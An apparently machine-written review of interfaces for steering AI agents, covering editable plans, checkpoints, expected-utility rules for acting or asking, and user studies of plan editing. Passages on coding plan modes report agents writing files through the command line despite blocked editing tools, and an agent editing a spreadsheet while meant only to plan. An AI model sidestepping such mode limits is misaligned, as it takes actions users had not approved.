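# Interfaces for steering AI agents: editable plans, checkpoints and input beyond typed prompts

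## What it means to steer an agent, and the limits of a typed request

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. Most agents today run on a large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text and responds to a written instruction, called a prompt, with text. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes such an agent as something that perceives its context, makes decisions and acts on them. Because an agent acts, unlike a chatbot, its mistakes can do more damage. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent able to shop for its user can also spend money in ways the user never intended, and that an agent able to run code can overwrite family photos.

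Steering an agent means influencing what it does between the request and the result. Typing a request is still the default way to begin, but designers have added plans that the user can edit, pauses for checking or permission, ways to stop and undo, and input by pointing, drawing or speech.

In this report, a run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the request to the final result. A run consists of steps, such as searching for flights or filling in a form. The trace is the record of the agent's actions during a run, their results, and any reasoning the agent wrote down.

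### A conference trip in eight steps

Suppose a user types, "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference, two nights, no more than €900 in total." An agent might carry this out as follows.

1. Check dates: open the conference website and note the dates and the address of the venue.
2. Search flights: list flights that fit those dates.
3. Choose flight: pick one.
4. Search hotels: list rooms for two nights.
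5. Choose hotel: pick one that keeps the total under €900.
6. Fill in forms: enter the traveller's details on a booking site.
7. Pay: charge the flight and the hotel to the user's card.
8. Email itinerary: send the details to the user's manager.

Mistakes in some of these steps are much harder to undo than in others. The agent can repeat a poor search in seconds, but a payment or an email reaches someone else and is hard to take back. The steps also depend on one another, so if the agent misreads the dates in step 1, it can do every later step correctly and still produce a useless trip. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, describe this as a cascade, in which one early error can force the user to redo the whole task.

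Before the run, the user can word the request, set limits and perhaps change the plan. While the agent works, they can answer its questions, allow or refuse an action, stop it or give it a new instruction. Afterwards, they can inspect the bookings, cancel them, or tell the agent what to do differently next time. Corrections get more expensive as the run proceeds. Swapping hotels is free at step 5, for example, but may mean paying a cancellation fee after step 7.

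Each of these moments also depends on information flowing from the agent to the user. Bansal and colleagues list what an agent has to convey, including what it can do, what it is doing and plans to do, whether it has met the goal, and what side effects it has caused. A user deciding whether to interrupt at step 6 would also want to know whether the agent can stop there without side effects, which Bansal and colleagues raise as an open question for any agent.

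### Why a typed request can fall short

In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a business trip and specifies the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent mistakes the trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting, and guided tours. Researchers in automated planning used to avoid such confusion by writing goals as sets of logical conditions in formal languages, which are precise but awkward for most people to use. Everyday language is easy to write but leaves much unspecified. Earlier voice assistants could rely on it because a request like setting an alarm for 8 am mapped onto one ready-made function. An agent has to turn a much vaguer request into many actions, and it can misread the request at each one.

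*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the instructions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between the machine's output and the person's judgment of whether it meets the goal. In the paper's example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. If a meter shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it over time and work out the rate mentally. A display of the rate removes that work. An agent that reports "Your trip is booked" resembles the first meter, because the user still has to open the confirmations, add up fare, room and taxes, and compare the sum with €900.

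Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that language models shift the difficulty to an earlier point. Norman's model of interaction has seven stages: a person sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies actions, executes them, perceives the response, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Designers mostly took the second stage for granted. With a prompt there are no menus or commands to work out, so forming the intention becomes most of the user's job. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's first, loose intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do and what a good result would look like. It has three parts:

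- The capability gap is not knowing how to frame the task so that the model can do it. The conference traveller may not know whether the agent can read a calendar.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request. "Near the venue" could mean a five-minute walk or the same side of the city.
- The intentionality gap is not having worked out what one wants well enough to judge the output. A traveller who never thought about the opening session will not notice that the flight lands an hour after it starts.

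Subramonyam and colleagues drew this theoretical account from cognitive psychology and developed it mainly through writing tasks, such as a toast for a friend's retirement. Parts of it will become outdated, because how much a small change in wording alters the output depends on the model, and models have improved since 2023. The intentionality gap should last longer, because a better model cannot infer a preference that the user has not yet formed, though it can ask. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge, and calls for both interfaces that make guidance easier and models that understand their users better.

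Follow-up prompts have problems too. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) notes that a request to edit one part of an output often leads the model to alter parts that should have stayed the same. An agent asked for a hotel closer to the venue might also change the flight. The paper also notes that mistakes stay in the conversation history and can affect later responses.

An agent can resolve an ambiguous request by asking the user what they meant. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a request for top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many researchers may share. The agent could ask which one the user means or infer it from the user's field and past citations. Asking is safer for a single request but becomes tiresome over many.

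### When typing is enough

Much of what people want from an assistant requires little steering. He et al. list playing a song, reporting the weather and finding an image as low-risk tasks that assistants already handled well, though not perfectly, from a plain instruction. The result arrives at once, the user can judge it at a glance, and a wrong song wastes only a few seconds.

Subramonyam and colleagues explain the same behaviour as a sensible trade-off. Working out a detailed intention takes effort, so people state only the goal when an adequate answer will do. Extra interface features can even get in the way. Bansal and colleagues describe an email assistant that keeps asking about tone and length for routine follow-ups, although the user has already made those preferences clear. Richer controls are therefore mainly justified for tasks that are long, unfamiliar or likely to have serious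 consequences if done wrong. The conference trip qualifies because it is moderately long and ends in a payment.

### Direct manipulation or delegation

The question of how much to hand over to an agent is older than language models. The computer scientists Ben Shneiderman (University of Maryland) and Pattie Maes (MIT Media Laboratory) debated it at two conferences in 1997. Excerpts appeared as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

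Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects and see the effect immediately. One demonstration, FilmFinder, plotted some 1,500 films by year and popularity and let users narrow the display with sliders. Another plotted 4,700 youth justice cases. The team first took some odd lines in the plot for a bug, but the lines were drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. Shneiderman's deeper argument was that people who can predict and control a system will take responsibility for what they do with it, while talk of intelligent agents invites them to blame the computer.

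Maes answered that sliders were no longer enough, because the web was vast, unstructured and always changing, its new users had little training, and overloaded people have to delegate. Her group had built Kasbah, a marketplace where a user could tell an agent to sell a music CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents. This is a typed request with a price limit and a deadline, much like the conference trip. Maes accepted that users who delegate give up control over details, as they do with a car mechanic, but she thought the time saved was worth it.

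The two ended up closer than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said users must be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive machinery could run below the surface if what the user saw stayed predictable. Part of the remaining disagreement came from their examples. Maes observed that Shneiderman worked with professionals and well-organised data, and said her own work concerned uses where errors do little harm. Today's agents work on the open web, which Maes had in mind, but they also take actions such as making payments, where Shneiderman's worry about responsibility is hard to dismiss. Events have since gone against Shneiderman's 1997 judgement that natural-language interaction had not been a success.

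### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a way to combine the two approaches in a mixed-initiative interface, where the person and the system can each take the lead. It set out twelve principles. Automation should offer real value over doing the job by hand. The system should allow for uncertainty about the user's goal, consider where the user's attention is, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and ask when a question would settle an important doubt. Users should be able to start and stop it directly, and to refine what it produces. The system should limit the harm from wrong guesses and do less when it is less sure. It should also behave courteously, remember recent interactions, and keep learning from the user.

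Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. If it could not identify a day, it opened the calendar at the likely week instead of guessing the day.

The choice among acting, asking and doing nothing follows from expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Compared with doing nothing, acting brings a benefit *B* if the user wants the action and a harm *C* if the user does not. Acting is better than doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). Asking is usually slightly worse than acting when the user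 wants the action, and much better when the user does not.

Invented values for step 7 of the trip, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the rule works.

| The agent's choice | User wants to pay now | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

With these numbers, the agent should do nothing if *p* is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and about 0.89, and pay without asking only if it is higher. If the booking is refundable, so that an unwanted payment scores 0.6 instead of 0, the upper threshold drops to about 0.67, which means the agent needs to ask permission less often when the user can reverse the action.

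Horvitz let LookOut's users set the values or the thresholds themselves. Zhou and colleagues observe that the rule covers single decisions, but the steps of an agent's long task depend on one another and their consequences add up. Whether to ask about the flight at step 3 depends partly on how much later work a wrong flight would spoil. Zhou and colleagues built a separate timing model for this problem.

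### Three meanings of "checkpoint"

Designers use the word "checkpoint" for three different things.

A scheduled check is a planned pause at which the user confirms that the work so far is right. In the trip, it might come after step 5, when the user looks over the dates, flight and hotel together. An approval gate is a pause before one particular action, which goes ahead only if the user allows it. The obvious places for one are before Pay and before Email itinerary. A saved state is a stored copy of earlier work that the user can return to, such as the trip after step 3, with a flight chosen but no hotel.

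Confusing them gives users false comfort. A user who approves the payment may look only at the amount and miss the wrong dates, which a scheduled check might have caught. Going back to a saved state restores the agent's files and choices but does not refund the card or unsend the email. A pause also does not necessarily include a check. Zhou and colleagues found that existing agents typically stopped because they lacked something, such as login details, and not to confirm that their work so far was correct.

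### Feeling in control, having control and getting a good result

Maes told the 1997 audience that users "must never feel out of control", then spoke of an interface in which the user "feels in control or has control". Feeling in control and having control are different, and studies of steering often measure only one. Felt control is how much control users say they have. Effective control is how much their input changes what the agent does in the way they intended. The outcome is the quality, speed or safety of the result, measured separately from what users feel.

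The clearest evidence that people can feel in control without having any effect comes from social media. Vaccaro and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran a larger test with 762 participants from a probability sample of US adults. Some saw a Twitter feed with no control, some had a working slider for the popularity of posts, and some had a slider that only shuffled the feed. The sham slider raised satisfaction only slightly, far less than the earlier work had reported, and only among people who used it. Satisfaction is not quite the same as feeling in control, and findings about feeds may not apply to agents, but the result is reason enough not to treat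 a user's satisfaction as proof that a control works.

A user can also have effective control of an agent and still get a worse result. Suppose the traveller deletes "Check dates" from the plan to save time, and the agent obeys and books the wrong week. In a study of 248 people working with an agent on everyday tasks, He and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Users' involvement helped to repair flawed plans and errors in execution, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also lowered people's confidence in their decisions.

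## Plans that a user can read and edit

A plan view shows the steps an agent intends to take and usually lets the user edit them. For the Lisbon trip, it might show all eight steps, from Check dates to Email itinerary, before the agent has searched for anything. The traveller could then delete the email to the manager or add a limit on the walk from the hotel to the venue without wasting any work. In co-planning, the user and the agent draw up or revise the plan together.

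A user can steer an agent through a plan view because the agent takes its instructions from the plan. If the user changes step 4, the agent should do something different at that step. Several other displays look similar on screen but work differently. A trace records actions the agent has already taken, so it is too late to change them. A to-do list helps an agent keep track of its progress, but the user often cannot edit it, and an entry such as "Hotels" gives little idea of what the agent will do. Displayed reasoning is text that a model writes while working out its next move. It may compare five airlines without settling on one, and the agent does not have to follow it. In practice these displays overlap, since many products tick off the steps of the plan as the agent completes them.

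### Lists, notebooks and graphs

Most plan views are lists. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets users add, change and remove steps in the list. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) shows the steps as a column of cards in a web browser. Each card has a label for the type of action, such as running code or changing a file. Users can reword, reorder or delete cards and attach constraints to them.

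In one demonstration, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, planned the training of an image classifier. In the terminal, the text window where such agents usually run, it asked which of two software frameworks to use but did not show the later steps. The cards showed the whole process from setup to final evaluation. The user added an instruction to save a copy of the model at regular intervals, and the agent followed it. Zhuang and colleagues presented walkthroughs like this one but reported no user study, so they provide evidence that an edit to a card reaches the agent, but not that cards help people plan better.

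A notebook lets the user run the plan one step at a time. Data scientists write programs in computational notebooks, which are documents made up of short cells of code. They run one cell, look at the result underneath, and then change the cell or move on. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cells of code with the steps of an agent's plan. The traveller could run "Search flights" alone, look at the fares, and reword the next step before running it.

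A graph shows which step needs which result. In a list, Search hotels comes after Choose flight, which suggests that the hotel search depends on the flight choice. In a graph, arrows run from Check dates to both Search flights and Search hotels. No arrow connects the two searches, so the agent can do them at the same time. An arrow does run from Choose flight to Choose hotel, because the fare determines how much of the €900 is left. Computer scientists call this a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every arrow has a direction and the arrows never form a loop. The drawback is that a user who changes a step may also have to correct its arrows.

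### Changing a graph in AMBIPOM

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of editing with a prototype named AMBIPOM. Its planner, a language model, divides a question into subtasks and assigns each one to an agent that specialises in code, mathematics, web search or everyday reasoning. The user sees the resulting graph beside a chat panel. Each step appears as a card showing its description, agent, inputs and outputs.

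The design sorts edits along three axes:

- Mode is structural if the user changes the graph directly, and semantic if the user describes the change in words and leaves the planner to make it.
- Scope is global if the edit can affect the whole plan, and targeted if it applies only to a part that the user has selected.
- Level is low for a single operation, such as adding a step or removing an arrow. It is high for an operation that combines several of these, such as merging two steps or splitting one.

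A rule then determines the new plan *P*′ from the current plan *P*, the part *S* that the user has selected, and the user's edit or comment Δ.

| Type of edit | New plan |
|---|---|
| Structural | *P*′ = apply(*P*, Δ) |
| Semantic and global | *P*′ = planner(*P*, Δ) |
| Semantic and targeted | *P*′ = planner(*S*, Δ) ⊕ (*P* ∖ *S*) |

"Apply" is ordinary software that performs exactly the operation it receives, and "Planner" is the language model, which writes new steps. In the last row, *P* ∖ *S* is everything outside the selection, and ⊕ means rejoining the rewritten part to it. The rewritten part fits only if it takes in and produces the same values as the part it replaces, so AMBIPOM freezes those values. It gives the planner only the selected steps and a specification of the boundary, leaving out the rest of the plan and the conversation because irrelevant detail can lead the planner to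 break the required format.

If the traveller decided that the hotel must be within ten minutes' walk of the venue, AMBIPOM's tools would offer four ways to make that change.

- **A low-level structural edit.** The traveller opens Search hotels and adds the limit to its description. The step now needs the venue's address, so the traveller also draws an arrow that carries the address from Check dates. Everything else stays as it was.
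- **A high-level structural edit.** The traveller splits Search hotels into List rooms and Keep rooms near the venue. The split preserves the existing connections, which means the traveller still has to add the address. With the automatic version of the tool, the planner works out how to divide the step.
- **Global feedback in words.** The traveller types, "The hotel must be within ten minutes' walk of the venue." The planner rewrites the whole plan. It can connect the address without help, but it may also alter the flight steps.
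- **Targeted feedback in words.** The traveller selects Search hotels and Choose hotel, then types the same sentence. The flight steps are safe. But if only the dates and the remaining budget flow into the selection, the planner cannot fetch the address from Check dates, because it may not change what comes in.

In early testing for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, users wanted to change single steps without regenerating the whole plan.

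### Why local edits often failed

He, Kim and colleagues asked 13 people from one industrial research laboratory to repair plans, each using both AMBIPOM and a simpler version that offered only global feedback and single changes to the graph. Each task paired a question, such as "What is the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books?", with a starting plan that could contain errors. Participants had to correct the plan and get the right answer.

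The additional tools did not lead to better plans. Participants answered 71% of the questions correctly with the simple version and 63% with the full one, and their plans scored 2.90 and 2.81 out of 3, respectively, for containing the necessary steps. Average times were almost identical, at a little over eight minutes. The full version reduced the reported mental effort of editing the graph from 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and slightly reduced the number of rounds of editing and running, from 3.6 to 3.4. But people performed more individual operations with it, about 45 compared with 30. Because there were so few participants, the researchers did not rely on significance tests, and the gap in correct answers is only four tasks out of 52. The study gives no reason to think the additional tools improve results, but it is too small to show that they make results worse.

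Participants' choices depended on how much effort an edit took and how much damage it might do. They said direct edits matched their intentions better than typed feedback did, although typing took less effort. One compared global feedback to rolling dice and worried that it could "blow up" the plan. Nobody named manual editing as their favourite method overall, but people kept returning to it for small repairs after using typed feedback for a larger change. They also checked less as the session went on, and by the second half some were accepting plausible answers without looking at the intermediate results, a problem that a richer editor doesn't solve.

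The researchers also built a benchmark to separate the planner's errors from the users'. They introduced known errors into 200 correct plans to produce 1,150 faulty ones, each with a written instruction for the repair. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, then tried to carry out the instructions under three conditions. It rewrote the whole plan, rewrote only the selected part, or translated the instruction into a sequence of single edits that ordinary software applied in order.

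For the arithmetic problems, the researchers also ran the repaired plans and counted how often they gave the right answer.

| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | Sequence of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.268 |
| Correct a description | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.907 |
| Change the agent for a step | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.860 |
| Merge consecutive steps | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.370 |
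| Merge parallel steps | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.167 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.545 | 0.553 |

These averages exclude runs that never produced a usable plan, which inflates the accuracy of the edit sequences in particular. Of the 250 edit-sequence runs, 53 failed because the model proposed an operation that the software could not apply. Counting those as wrong answers lowers the accuracy from 0.553 to about 0.44.

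Both local methods protected the rest of the plan. Rewriting only the selected part left every step outside it unchanged throughout the benchmark. The edit sequences did the same on the arithmetic problems, the only ones they were tested on. Global rewriting altered up to about 3% of the steps outside the target, depending on the repair. Local methods also did well when the fault lay inside a single step, such as a wrong description, but did badly when the repair required new connections. A missing step usually has to receive a value from one part of the plan and pass a result to another. If the planner has no access to the other parts and can't alter the boundary, it can write a sensible step that nothing else uses. The edit sequences failed instead because each operation depends on the state in which the earlier ones left the graph, so a small mistake at the start spoils the operations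 that follow.

Average accuracy rose from 0.545 to 0.657 when the planner could read the whole plan but rewrite only the selected part. When it could also change the selection's boundary, accuracy fell to 0.506 because changes spread beyond the selected part.

The exact figures will soon be out of date. When the researchers had three models write plans for the 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read, while the newer GPT-5-mini produced only five faulty ones. Better models will write plans that need fewer repairs, and will probably make those repairs more reliably. But even a very capable model lacks the information it needs if it is given only two steps of an eight-step plan. He, Kim and colleagues suggest showing users which steps and arrows an edit would change, and checking that the parts still fit together, before the edit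 takes effect.

### Sharing out the steps in Cocoa

AMBIPOM's users could decide what the agents should do, and Cocoa also lets users decide which steps to do themselves. Feng and colleagues designed Cocoa for scientific researchers, who often plan their work in a shared project document. The researcher highlights a question in the document, and the agent proposes several plans. The researcher chooses one, which appears as a bulleted list with a switch on each step that assigns it to the agent or the researcher.

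A run can proceed continuously or one step at a time, and it stops at any step assigned to the user. The user can also open a finished step and correct its output, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarises them. This leaves the plan itself unchanged. On the Lisbon trip, the traveller could remove three noisy hotels from the results of Search hotels, and Choose hotel would then work from the shorter list.

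The idea for the switch came from interviews with nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding and understanding literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that ideas came from tinkering with papers, so handing over that work would remove part of its value. A traveller might assign "Choose hotel" to themselves because they know what they like and would find it tedious to explain.

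Cocoa also lets users replan, which means changing the remaining steps after a run has begun. This is useful because people often learn what they want from the first results. If the "Search flights" step shows that the only affordable return leaves a day later, the traveller can change the hotel search to three nights. Many systems separate planning from execution, as did the 248-person experiment on everyday tasks. When an edit means that later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa removes them and proposes replacements. Users cannot run steps out of order, because a later step may depend on an earlier result.

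In a laboratory study, 16 researchers in computer science and related fields used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and a chat window for another. Both interfaces used the same agent, built on GPT-4o. Participants rated how easily they could steer the system towards doing something helpful, giving Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 and the chat window 3, a statistically significant difference. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use, with medians of 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for chat, or on a combined measure of usefulness, where both scored 3.5.

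The steerability score measures how much control participants felt they had, but recordings of the sessions show that their behaviour changed too. In Cocoa, participants spent 15% of their time working on steps and their outputs, compared with 3% asking for equivalent changes in chat. They spent 34% of their time just reading output, down from 54% in chat. They accepted most of the agent's steps as written. Across all sessions, they completed 86 steps and edited 28 of them, or 32.6% (the paper's table misprints this as 36.5%). They reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four.

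It is less clear which control made the difference. The chat window had no editable plan, no step-by-step running and no way to correct an output directly, so the study tested these controls only in combination. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a version without step-by-step running would have been a useful comparison. They also did not independently measure the quality of the research, and participants' ratings of usefulness did not improve.

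Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on real projects. In the lab, most had assigned every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and one because time seemed short. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, developing arguments and deciding what was new about a project. One regularly kept the final step because it concerned the main innovation, which they did not trust the agent with. Another kept the papers from an earlier search and reworked only the step after it.

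When Cocoa replanned during that week, it replaced outdated steps, but some participants wanted to keep them because the old results were still useful. The researchers propose adding branches so that a user could try a new direction without losing the previous one. The seven participants were volunteers who had already used the system, and they had nothing to compare it with, so the deployment is better evidence of how people divide work with an agent than of how much they gain from it.

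### Plan review in current products

Editable plans for language models appeared in data analysis before they became common in coding tools. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) broke an analysis into parts and let analysts edit the model's plan. According to *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), the controls made participants feel more in control but made no difference to task performance.

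Coding agents now commonly offer a plan mode, in which the agent investigates, asks questions if the request is unclear, and writes a plan. It changes files only after the user approves the plan. Cursor, an AI code editor, introduced its version in October 2025, and Google added one to its command-line agent in March 2026. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes Google's version as a read-only mode in which the agent can search and read code but cannot modify it.

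Claude Code works in a similar way. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the user can respond to a finished plan in three main ways: approve it and let the agent continue with few interruptions, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and say what should change. The user can also press a keyboard shortcut to open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it directly. When users approve a plan, they decide both that it is right and how closely they will supervise the work. A developer may have a clear opinion about the plan but give little thought to how much supervision the work needs.

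xAI's coding agent lets users comment on particular lines. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, a documentation page updated in July 2026, the company recommends planning for unclear requirements and far-reaching changes, and advises against it for obvious bug fixes or renaming. The page is also frank about the limits of the protection. Plan mode blocks the agent's editing tools but not its command line, through which it can still write to files, and the block does not extend to the helper agents it starts. In Claude Code, a second model or a permission prompt normally screens such commands during planning, although this does not apply if the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks for that session.

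Developers have found it difficult to keep an agent in the right mode. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an early design in which the main agent switched itself into a planning state and sometimes failed to leave it, so someone had to intervene manually. The later design gives planning to a separate agent. Kumar and colleagues also separated planning from editing in their work on spreadsheets, after a single agent with instructions for both sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. Their planning agent has no editing tools, which is a firmer safeguard than an instruction not to use them.

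Plans for code contain more than a list of steps. A sample in Anthropic's training material, for a page where customers check the status of a claim, lists the files that will change, the order of work, one service's limit of 50 requests per second, and the tests that will show the page works. The last two help a reviewer most because they expose assumptions and define success in advance. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, some developers had several agents criticise a plan to find its gaps. One had the agent return to the plan at every step because agents otherwise tended to forget the product's direction.

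Real plans can be long. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 public software projects and found 85 saved plan files, averaging 876 words. Only seven of the files showed any revision after developers first saved them, but this is weak evidence of how often developers edit plans, since changes made before the first save leave no record. The sample is also uneven, since one of the ten projects it came from supplied 66 of the 85 files.

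In most products, users edit a plan by rewriting its text or asking the agent for a new version. In June 2026 Kumar and colleagues surveyed Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, the agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor and the spreadsheet agent Shortcut AI. All five asked clarifying questions and reported progress on the plan, but none let users manipulate individual steps in the plan display or run only part of the plan. Research agents, which search the web and write a report, gave users even less control. Feng and colleagues note that Google's Gemini Deep Research could regenerate its plan in response to a comment, but users could not take part once the research began.

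Kumar and colleagues built the missing features into a prototype for Microsoft Excel, which led to the plan mode now in Excel's Copilot assistant. It limits a plan to seven steps of one sentence each. Users can add, remove, reword and reorder steps, or run the plan up to a chosen point and inspect the spreadsheet. In a study, 24 spreadsheet users completed one task with the plan mode and one without. Only ten changed the first plan, six ran part of a plan, and two edited a step directly. Yet 14 spoke favourably about being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

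Participants did most of their steering before there was a plan to edit. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions, and 44% of the requirements they gave in plan mode came from those answers. They then asked for fewer corrections to the finished spreadsheet, but the spreadsheets were much the same with or without a plan. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agent asked about things that users would have mentioned later or that it would have included without asking. Because participants seldom changed the plan, the agent's choice of questions may have shaped the result more than the editing tools did.

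## Does reviewing a plan lead to better results?

Designers offer plan review because they expect an agent to do better work if someone has read and corrected its plan first. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recommends it after finding that users had little control over the quality of a plan once they had typed the first prompt, and often felt trapped while the agent carried out a poor one. The expectation depends on four premises:

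1. The plan shows what matters. If the agent is about to book the wrong week in Lisbon, something in the plan gives it away.
2. Users notice the faults that are visible in the plan.
3. Users' edits repair those faults and leave the sound steps alone.
4. The agent then follows the plan.

If any of them fails, a user can spend several minutes on a plan and get the same trip as before or a worse one.

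### What a plan leaves out

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level action. A plan has to be much shorter than the work it describes, so it leaves out such details. For example, the step "Fill in forms" does not show a traveller which check-in date the agent will enter.

In the 248-person experiment by He and colleagues, the agent worked from a plan that deserved full marks in 717 cases, but still got the task wrong in 235 of them. In about half of those failures, it chose the right action but gave it a wrong value. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed either problem.

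More detailed plans would expose more of these errors, but fewer people would read them, so Kumar and colleagues told their spreadsheet agent to leave out implementation details. By contrast, the 85 saved coding plans that Abubakar and colleagues collected most often covered the implementation steps, the files involved and the tests. None clarified requirements or explored alternative designs, so a reviewer could see how the agent would work but had less chance to see whether it had understood the job.

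A plan's apparent quality can also be a poor guide to the result. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded plans for simulated household tasks, and the correlation between a plan's grade and the agent's success never exceeded 0.18. One likely reason is that the grades varied little, with most near the maximum. A study by He and colleagues used a wider range of plans and found a correlation of 0.40. Its agent succeeded 1.8% of the time with the worst plans, 59% with middling ones and about two-thirds of the time with the best. Some of that difference comes from the tasks themselves, because the worst plans came mostly from one task. Still, the figures suggest that catching a badly broken plan helps much more than polishing a decent one.

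### Whether users notice the faults

He and colleagues recruited participants online and gave each of them six everyday tasks to do with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The experiment had four conditions, which combined two ways of planning with two ways of carrying out the plan. Participants either had to accept the agent's plan or could add, delete, reword and split its steps. The agent then either ran alone or proposed one action at a time, which the participant could approve, correct with written feedback or replace. Three of the tasks started with a correct plan and three with a flawed one.

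The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and graded each plan from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the plan covered every requirement with all the necessary details. Trust counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted a plan graded lower.

Calibrated trust averaged 0.51 when participants had no involvement and 0.50 in each of the other three conditions. Half of the original plans were correct, so a participant who trusted every plan would have scored 0.5. The results for individual tasks suggest that many participants came close to doing that. Between 75% and 97% judged the plan correctly on the three tasks that started with a good plan, but only 3% to 27% did on the three that started with a flawed one. Letting participants edit the plan did not make them significantly better at judging it on any task, and made them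 slightly worse on one.

He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible. They were tidy and logically ordered, and they covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", although a couple clearly needed another look. Practice may not help much, since AMBIPOM's users checked less as their sessions went on.

### When edits helped and when they did harm

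Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The table shows what happened to the plans and the final results. An execution counted as correct if it did what the task asked, even if the agent took harmless extra actions such as an additional search. Where the table gives two grades for edited plans, the first is for people involved only in planning and the second is for people involved in both planning and execution.

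| Task | Original plan | Edited plans | Correct with no involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
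| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing lowered the average quality of the plans by a small but statistically significant amount. The differences in average accuracy were not significant, but the averages combine opposite effects on different tasks. In task 1, the plan put two currency exchanges into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange unless the user split the step, as some did. In task 4, the plan was already perfect, so editing could only make it worse.

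Whether plan review improves results therefore depends on how often the agent's plans are wrong. Editing raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the currency task and lowered it by nearly 14 in the alarm task. If those two tasks were typical, which they may not be, review would improve average accuracy only when more than half of the plans were flawed. Better models write fewer faulty plans, so reviewers have less to repair, but a careless edit is still just as harmful.

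In task 6, the plan for the trip was correct, but at one step the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Users involved in execution could see and replace that choice, and about 22% of them got a correct result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who let the agent run alone. He and colleagues concluded that involvement in execution helped more consistently than involvement in planning, although task 6 was the only task where it made a significant difference to accuracy.

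On a standard workload questionnaire, people who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people involved in execution reported more effort.

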